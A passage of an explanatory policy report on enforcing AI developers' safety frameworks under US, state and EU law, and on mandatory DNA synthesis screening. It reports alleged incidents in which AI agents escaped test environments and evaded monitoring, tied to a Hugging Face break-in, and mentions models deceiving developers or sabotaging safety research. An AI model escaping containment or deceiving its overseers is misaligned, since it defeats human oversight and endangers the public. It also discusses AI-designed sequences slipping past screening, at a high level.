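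The FTC could treat a safety framework in the same way. It would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was important to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the untested model hurt someone. Importance to consumers' choices would be harder to show for a framework than for a privacy policy, because few people read about a chatbot's biological weapons tests before choosing it. The FTC also cannot usually fine a company for a first deception, and it could fine Facebook because the company was already under an order.

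On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the agency had opened the inquiry during the summer, before the White House accord of September 29. Two weeks after the confirmation, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials would help it compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

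The FTC's power to make these demands is significant in itself, because a pledge alone gives outsiders no right to see internal records. The demands do not mean that the FTC has found a violation. When *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) described the inquiry on October 1, the agency had not said whether it had found one, and it had announced no charges by early December.

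#### The states' lawsuits

States have their own consumer protection laws, and several have gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that eight more states sued OpenAI separately on October 14, claiming that it had advertised ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to harm. These cases mainly concern conversations with a chatbot, but the legal theory would also fit a developer that misdescribed its tests for catastrophic risk.

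On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If Bonta can prove this, the case will show that a developer's account of its own safety practices can be the basis of a legal claim.

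Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

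The total could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both of the named OpenAI defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000:

80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

But a court could instead count each misleading message to customers as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing a medical device, at only $1,250 per violation.

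OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

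Private groups are using the same state law. On November 12 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies responsible for Elon Musk's AI business. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote years of the developers' warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. They also cite the filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

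The groups can ask for a court order but not for penalties. They must first show that they themselves lost money or property, which is a serious obstacle to suing over a catastrophe that has not happened.

OpenAI also made one promise directly to a regulator, California attorney general Rob Bonta. When he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. Such an agreement is easier to enforce than a pledge because the state is a party to it. But Bonta could obtain it only because OpenAI needed his approval for the restructuring.

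### A duty to report

The federal government briefly required developers to report on their tests. In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI (Executive Order 14110) told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests.

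The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Anyone who willfully disobeys a requirement under the act can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but prison might worry its executives.

The order did not require a company to follow its own framework. A developer that skipped the biological weapons test could have complied by truthfully reporting the tests it did run, though officials could still have noticed the gap and asked about it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule, and Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

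In June 2026 Trump signed his own executive order, which provides for government review of powerful models before release. The order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in a leaked draft. An adviser quoted by PPC Land attributed the change to industry pressure. The next president can end such an arrangement as quickly as it was created.

### California's penalty for breaking a framework

SB 53 covers the skipped test. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2026), a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. The same penalty applies if the developer fails to publish a framework, makes certain false statements about its compliance or fails to report an incident as the law requires. Only the attorney general can sue for the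 penalty.

He would have to show what the framework required and that the company didn't do it. He would not need to find a misled customer or wait for someone to be hurt. The case is simple once he has the records if the framework says the company "will" run the test, but he probably has no case if it says the company "may" run it. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks use the weaker wording for important steps.

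The first public accusation under the act depended on wording of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as a high cybersecurity risk under its framework. The framework calls for special safeguards on such models to prevent behavior such as deceiving developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had also graded the Seoul frameworks, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

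OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with the ability to act independently over long periods. But OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

This defense exposes a weakness in the law, because OpenAI wrote the framework itself and published its clarification only when it released the model that raised the question. A court might read unclear wording against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts. It might equally hesitate to penalize a company when the rule's meaning was in doubt. By early December the state had not announced any penalty over the model.

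#### Why SB 53 is not at the front of California's lawsuit

Bonta cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, in the title of his complaint against OpenAI. SB 53 could still matter, because violating another law can make a business practice "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But the older laws offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not, including an order to change how OpenAI tests its models.

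SB 53's reporting rules also fit the Hugging Face break-in poorly. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt in the break-in. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in was alarming mainly for what it suggested about later models, and lawyers could dispute whether that meets the clause's standard.

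The California Legislature anticipated some of this, writing in the act's findings that it wanted more transparency but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". The act penalizes a company for breaking its own rules but lets it write rules that fall short of due care.

#### Finding out about a breach

An attorney general can't enforce a framework if he doesn't know that a developer skipped a test. Employees are the most likely to report it, and SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue employers that retaliate against them, according to the law firm Steptoe. From January 1, 2027, the state will publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents. The law firm ZwillGen says the information will be anonymous and combined, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which company was responsible.

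Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly outside audits from 2028. An auditor who compared the framework with the company's test records could find the missing test without a whistleblower's help. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, as they do for financial audits, an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has produced no cases. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Tripling the penalty will do little to deter a company with billions in revenue, although a second public finding against it could drive away customers.

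### The EU's larger fines

The EU's AI Act carries the largest fines. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

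Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that would help to assess or reduce the risks. The EU arrangement therefore makes it easier for a regulator to check a company's conduct than California's does, but harder for the public.

The code is voluntary, so the Commission can't fine a company just for departing from it. It must prove that the company broke the Act, intentionally or through negligence. But a signatory that skipped a test in its own framework would find it hard to rely on the code in its defense. It would have to show that it had met its legal duties in some other way, as Meta, which didn't sign the code, must do from the start.

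Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also fine a developer that withholds information or refuses access to a model. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and withdrawal could cost the developer more than the fine.

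Those powers were only four months old in early December, and no fine was publicly known. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. How much the larger fines deter companies will depend on whether the Commission is willing to impose them on American firms while the US government is hostile to foreign regulation of AI.

### The incentive to promise less

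Penalties can make companies more careful about what they promise. Under SB 53, a developer that commits to ten specific tests breaks its promise if it skips any of them, so it is safer to promise only to "consider appropriate testing", which is almost impossible to violate. The act limits this vagueness somewhat by listing the subjects a framework must cover.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document it writes to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later it removed the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy, though there is no evidence that the law prompted the change. Even if the pledge had remained, it is doubtful that California could have enforced it under SB 53, because the policy was separate from the compliance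 framework. A prosecutor would probably have had to argue that the policy misled the public.

This problem affects the EU's law less because the law's duties do not depend on what a company chooses to promise. A developer with a vague framework must still show the Commission that it has assessed and reduced the risks. The Commission must then decide how much testing is enough, a judgment that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reluctant to leave to California in 2024.

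## Why did the developers turn to synthetic DNA?

A developer can train its own model to refuse dangerous questions about biology, but it can't control a competitor's model or one that anyone can download and modify. Someone trying to build a virus from its genetic code would usually have to buy DNA, whichever model they consulted. A company that checks DNA orders might therefore stop an attack that every AI safeguard had missed. Mandatory checks would also place very little burden on AI developers, because the duties would fall on the companies that make DNA.

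Some companies that sell synthetic DNA had been checking orders voluntarily for more than sixteen years when the AI developers published their letter in June 2026. Two presidents had tried to make the checks a condition of federal research funding, but neither had produced a lasting rule. The evidence on whether AI made a biological attack easier was mixed. By 2025 AI models were beating specialists on tests of laboratory knowledge, but beginners who used them in a real laboratory did not clearly do better than those who didn't.

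### How an order works

Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine assembles from chemicals, following a sequence the customer supplies. Researchers order it to develop vaccines, study genes and engineer microbes. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) describes the usual ordering process. A customer designs a sequence and sends it to a company, which checks both the sequence and the customer or hires another firm to do so. The company then makes and ships the DNA, or refuses the order and may alert the authorities.

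Software compares the sequence with a database of genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Specialists use the term "sequence of concern" for a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to one of these. Legitimate orders can also produce a match, because vaccine researchers order parts of pathogens and dangerous organisms share some genes with harmless ones. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that members of the industry's main consortium therefore have an expert review each match. The expert can accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it.

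To verify a customer, the company first compares their name, address and institution with government lists of restricted buyers. If the order contains material from a regulated pathogen, the company also independently confirms the customer's identity and asks what the DNA is for. A university laboratory that has published papers on the pathogen is easier to verify than a new company with no publications.

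The company also keeps a record of the order for at least eight years, under the consortium's rules. The record can help investigators trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer after it has shipped, and knowing this may deter a buyer from trying.

Most of the expense of screening DNA orders is in checking customers. Free software can already screen sequences, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that helped organize the June 2026 letter. The guide cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

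### Why control the order?

IFP and its research partners compared DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They preferred DNA partly because almost every way of engineering a pathogen requires it, and partly because a DNA order, unlike an order for pipettes, reveals something about its purpose. The market is also concentrated, with about 200 companies selling gene-length DNA and roughly 70 percent of them in the United States, China and the European Union.

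IFP advocates for screening, so its ranking is not neutral. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was more cautious. It thought screening would work best against accidental orders and unsophisticated attackers, because a capable state or group could make its own DNA. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, could weaken screening further. The commission also warned that a law in one country might drive customers to another.

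Voluntary screening also puts the companies that do it at a commercial disadvantage, because they pay for software and staff while competitors that don't screen can charge less. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* argues that this rewards the companies that take fewer precautions. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, so the share that screens is probably higher.

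In IFP's model, screening has little benefit until more than half of providers do it, after which the benefit rises quickly. IFP proposes a target of 80 percent. The model depends on assumptions about how attackers would behave, and there is little evidence to test them against, since IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

These pressures explain why many DNA companies want the government to regulate them. They already pay for screening, so a mandate would mainly add costs for competitors that don't screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support a mandate but warn that it could entrench large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. In 2023, Marc Andreessen made the same argument about licensing AI. With DNA screening, DNA companies might support regulation because they would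 profit from it, while AI developers are closer to supporting it on principle.

### The rules before June 2026

Concern about synthetic DNA is much older than modern AI. In 2002 scientists in New York built a working poliovirus from its published sequence, using commercially available DNA. IFP estimates that the work cost $300,000 and that the genetic material would now cost less than $1,000. A few companies soon began to screen DNA orders. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London, which showed how uneven the checks were.

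#### From the consortium to federal guidance

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009. They agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and obey the relevant laws. According to Epstein and colleagues, industry had begun this work partly to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned.

The US health department published its own draft guidance eight days after the consortium's launch, and a final version in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants, but a 2015 study found that most companies followed it. The study also said the government could strengthen compliance by requiring grant recipients to buy only from companies that screened. In October 2023 the department extended the guidance to RNA, shorter sequences and makers of benchtop synthesizers,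 but it still had no legal force.

Two states tried to go further. California passed a law in 2022 that directs its state university system to buy from companies with safeguards. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required DNA companies to be certified, but its sponsors withdrew it. The Maryland Tech Council had opposed the bill because it wanted federal regulation "rather than a patchwork of state laws". OpenAI made the same argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024.

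#### Biden's framework

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which also required AI developers to report on their training and tests, was the first serious attempt to require DNA screening. The order directed the White House science office to write a screening framework, and directed agencies to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed it. Biden put this in an order about AI because his administration feared that AI would make synthetic DNA easier to misuse.

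The science office published the final framework in September 2024. Companies would have to screen orders, verify customers who bought sequences of concern or benchtop synthesizers, report suspicious purchases and keep records for at least three years. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages. The basic requirements were due to start on April 26, 2025. Stricter ones, including checks on sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), would have followed on October 13, 2026.

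The framework relied on the government's power as a customer. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimates that about 75 percent of life sciences research has federal funding, so a DNA company that ignored the framework would have lost access to much of the market. But it did not cover research without federal money, and it let companies vouch for their own compliance. Federal agencies were supposed to supply technical standards and realistic tests, but had not finished them when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

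#### Trump's order and the missed deadline

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), on May 5, 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to start. He gave the science office 90 days, until August 3, to revise or replace the framework. By November 1, the office also had to produce a strategy for screening in research without federal funding, and to propose legislation if the government lacked the power to carry out the strategy.

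On paper, Trump's order was tougher than Biden's. It would make compliance a condition of payment in every federal life sciences grant. A scientist or institution that broke the rules could lose current funding and become ineligible for new grants for up to five years.

But the science office missed both deadlines, and neither document had appeared when the AI developers published their letter on June 3, 2026, ten months after the first was due. The delay left laboratories unsure which rules applied. Some researchers thought the voluntary guidance of 2023 was still in effect, while others believed the 2024 framework had replaced it. Epstein and colleagues conclude that Trump's order canceled the framework, although the order only directs officials to revise or replace it.

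Legislators had begun to act by then. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and two US senators introduced a screening bill in January 2026.

### The developers' biological thresholds

After Dario Amodei warned the Senate about AI-assisted biological attacks in July 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote biological thresholds into their safety frameworks. The thresholds concern uplift, or how much AI improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. Roughly, each company asks whether a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

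In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters meant to block help with such weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks online. It treated the system as highly capable in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

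These precautions don't show that either model would have made an attack more likely to succeed. They also covered only the companies' own products. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the developers' association, lists DNA screening among the measures that could make misuse less likely to succeed even if an AI model has helped.

### A test of virology knowledge

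The June 2026 letter, reproduced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), claims that AI systems outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields. The letter does not name a study, but the claim appears to rest on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025.

Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment failed. Troubleshooting matters because beginners following a published method usually get stuck, and they used to need an experienced colleague to explain what had gone wrong. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures related skills rather than knowledge of how to make a weapon.

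Many of the questions also require the reader to interpret an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, used only the 107 questions that need no image from a version with 279. It cautions that its results do not apply to the whole test. Scores from different versions may therefore not be comparable. The report also cautions that the test measures practical knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

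One signatory, Christine Wormuth, made a more careful claim than the one in the letter. Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wrote that AI outperforms "many PhD-level virologists" on such questions. Her claim is easier to defend because a model can outperform the average specialist without outperforming the best ones.

### Tests of the screening itself

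AI could also help dangerous orders get past screening software. In October 2025 a team from Microsoft, several DNA and screening companies and other organizations reported that AI protein-design tools could produce sequences that some screening programs failed to recognize. The team helped develop a fix. In a second round of tests, the updated software flagged all but 3 percent of the dangerous orders, according to Epstein and colleagues.

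The Microsoft study supports screening because the companies fixed most of the problem once they knew about it, before any known attack had exploited it. But it also counts against relying on screening, because the fix was incomplete and better design tools may open new gaps, so the software will need continual updates. A sequence that passes screening might not work as its designer intended, so the study measured the software's weaknesses more directly than the danger to the public.

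Human and commercial failures may matter more for now. In a 2024 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA that could have contributed to a dangerous pathogen. The consortium, which included 12 of the 38, called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories. It said its members had screened the orders correctly.

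The consortium's objection has some merit. Companies should be willing to supply a respected laboratory, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle a stranger's order. IFP says later studies confirmed that screening was inadequate, but these are unpublished, so outsiders can't check them. IFP also argues that getting more companies to screen orders should come before solving AI-assisted evasion, because even excellent software can't catch orders at companies that don't use it.

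### The laboratory trial

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

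The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. They then had to work out their methods and choose materials without help from other people.

The five tasks used a virus common in gene therapy research to model the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues registered this measure before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

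| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Outside forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure, which is far too little to show whether AI helped or hurt. The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It also got further through the experiments, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

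After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model to learn more from the few successes. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would succeed without AI, about 28 would succeed with it, with a plausible range of 15 to 52. They also estimated about an 86 percent chance that AI helped at least somewhat.

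The trial's main weakness is that few people in either group finished. With success rates this low, it would have detected a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks only about 36 percent of the time. The result is good evidence against the large improvement that researchers and forecasters expected, but weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder whose co-founders later signed the June 2026 letter. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which reviewed the risks of publishing the results and approved publication. The funders advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

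### Why the test and the trial disagree

The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can answer an expert's well-framed questions, while the laboratory trial measured what beginners could do with a model's answers. A beginner may not know which question to ask, or notice when the model is wrong. This mattered most when participants had to assemble DNA, because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

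Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something. A laboratory mistake may also go unnoticed for days while it ruins all the work that follows, whereas a test question ends when the model answers it.

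Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the virology test relies heavily on images. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The two results are compatible because a model can answer questions about a failed experiment better than most virologists and still give a beginner only modest help in the laboratory. The letter's signatories acknowledged that the evidence about present threats was "genuinely mixed". The test score would overstate the risk if taken as a measure of how dangerous a beginner had become, but the trial does not prove that the models are safe.

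### What 2025 models can tell us about later ones

The trial tested people using the models available in mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for newer models. Some later tools specialize in biology and make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and beginners are likely to get better at using AI.

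Better models would probably help most with mistakes caused by bad information, such as choosing the wrong materials. They might help less with unsteady hands or poor technique, unless the work moves to automated laboratories, where AI could direct machines. A single trial can't show how fast the benefit is growing. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with newer models and more participants, ideally over a longer period so that more people finish.

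The trial also did not test whether AI would help someone obtain dangerous material from a company that screens its orders, because Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and the DNA they needed. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project either. A few people succeeded using only the internet, which suggests that lack of knowledge was never a complete barrier, even without AI.

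The Frontier Model Forum separates the risk that AI will lower barriers for people without expertise from the risk that it will help experts create worse threats than they could before. The trial addresses only the first risk. Screening also works better against the first risk, because an expert with money and equipment is more likely to be able to make DNA without ordering it.

How much of this evidence a legislator needs before requiring screening depends on what the requirement is for. Epstein and colleagues found that some experts consider it largely for show, because they think existing oversight already keeps research laboratories safe. Others want it mainly to protect the DNA industry from liability and from the business damage a single disaster would cause, which is a reason that doesn't depend on AI. Only the argument that AI will put engineered pandemics within many more people's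 reach depends on newer models being more capable than the trial's modest result suggests.

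## What does the June 2026 letter ask for, and how did the earlier record shape it?

The June 2026 letter asks US legislators to require the makers of DNA and DNA-making machines to check orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, verify their customers and keep records. None of these duties would fall on AI developers. Most of the letter's content came from a biosecurity campaign that began before AI companies took an interest in it. The developers' earlier warnings about biological risks help explain why they signed. There is less evidence that they turned to DNA regulation because they couldn't agree on rules for AI models.

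### The requests, one by one

The letter, which FAI reproduces in full, is about 500 words long. Its main request is mandatory screening of orders for synthetic nucleic acids, such as DNA and RNA, and of the equipment needed to make them. The equipment matters because a laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make its own DNA instead of ordering it. The signatories want the makers of these machines to check synthesis requests too, but they don't explain how that would work once a machine is in a customer's laboratory. IFP wrote the day after the letter that nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop machines, so this part of the request had the least preparation behind it.

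Companies would also have to verify that a customer is legitimate before shipping an order. The letter doesn't define legitimacy or suggest what a company should do with a customer who has a plausible purpose but no published research.

The third duty is to record orders and the sequences in them. Someone could divide a virus's genome into pieces that look harmless alone and buy them from several companies. With good records, investigators could put the pieces back together and find the buyer. But each company would see only its own orders, and the letter does not ask companies to pool their records, so the records would help mainly after investigators had become suspicious.

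The signatories add that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know an order can be traced. IFP supports this with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had the device.

The comparison with car theft has limits. If 2 percent of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals 50 at random has about a 64 percent chance of taking at least one that does. Someone planning a single biological attack places far fewer orders, so a small risk on each order adds up to much less. IFP's own model reflects this, with almost no benefit from DNA screening until more than half of companies do it.

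The letter asks Congress to act "this session", which meant before early January 2027. It praises the legislative efforts underway but doesn't name a bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) that Josh Wentzel, a signatory who works for one of the organizers, hoped Congress would pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill.

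The signatories also suggest that states consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to achieve "a consistent national standard rather than a patchwork of conflicting laws". If every state copied the same guidelines, the laws would match even if Congress did nothing, but two states could follow the letter's advice and still end up with different rules because the guidelines differ. The DNA industry's consortium tells its members to keep records for at least eight years, while President Biden's 2024 framework asked for at least three.

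The letter does not mention penalties, inspections or which agency should be in charge. Jason Gammack, who heads the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies and signed the letter, considers enforcement essential. Gammack wrote in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a regulation without audits or consequences is "simply a voluntary guideline wearing a government-issued name tag". Leaving out these details probably made the letter easier to sign, as it had with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. But unlike that statement, the June letter contains a policy that a legislator could turn into a bill.

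### A cautious claim about AI

The signatories cite AI's performance compared with virologists, but they admit the evidence on present-day threats is "genuinely mixed". They see only "a real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, and they give no date for when this might happen.

They also write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments have recognized the biosecurity case for decades. That is true of screening itself, since an accidental order or a malicious customer is dangerous whether or not anyone involved has used AI.

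The letter's signatories ask Congress to act quickly because of "the pace at which the underlying technology is changing", and AI is the only new technology they describe. A reader who thinks AI makes little difference can still support a mandate, but has less reason to think it must pass in 2026 rather than a few years later.

### Who organized and signed it

According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the letter appeared late in the evening of June 3, and its primary organizers were two think tanks, the nonpartisan Institute for Progress (IFP) and the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI).

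FAI's copy of the letter lists about 70 main signatories and nearly 60 additional ones. The best known are the heads of four AI developers: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also signed, but nobody on the list gives xAI as an affiliation. Five people from OpenAI and its charitable foundation signed, more than from any other developer. One of them, Jason Kwon, wrote OpenAI's 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047.

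Executives from several DNA companies signed, including four from Twist Bioscience and three from Ansa. One of the Twist signers, James Diggans, also chairs the board of the industry's screening consortium. Their support matters because their companies would have to obey the law, but they don't represent the whole industry. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) names four companies that control much of the market for bulk DNA: Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. Of these, only Twist had executives sign. One scientist from Integrated DNA Technologies signed, and nobody from GenScript or Thermo Fisher did. Their absence doesn't mean they oppose a mandate.

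Some signatories are skeptical of dramatic claims about AI, including Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Others work on open models, including Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, one of the organizations that had asked for changes to SB 1047 to protect open-source developers. DNA screening suits both supporters of open models and people who fear them, because it doesn't restrict what anyone can publish or download and it works regardless of which model a customer has used.

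The signatories also include two former White House biosecurity directors, the Nobel Prize-winning protein designer David Baker, and Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies. Ben Brooks, who also signed, called the group "unusual bedfellows" in a comment reproduced in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). He called the issue important and tractable, and hoped the letter would help prompt Congress to act.

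The developers and the biosecurity campaigners overlapped somewhat. Joshua Monrad, who signed the letter and co-founded the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, is an author of the Institute for Progress's guide to DNA screening. The institute lists him as a biosecurity advisor with the OpenAI Foundation. This shows that the foundation had contact with the campaign, but not that OpenAI drafted the letter or paid for it.

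### How the press and Congress received it

*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the letter, in a story that Mint also carried, and described it as adding to the pressure on lawmakers to address AI's risks. The famous signatories drew attention that DNA screening rarely gets. Dean Ball, a signatory and senior fellow at FAI, wrote that he and many others expected a sudden leap in AI's biological abilities soon. Will Poff-Webster, a former Senate staffer, recalled that when he raised AI's biosecurity risks there, people were often surprised that AI could do such things.

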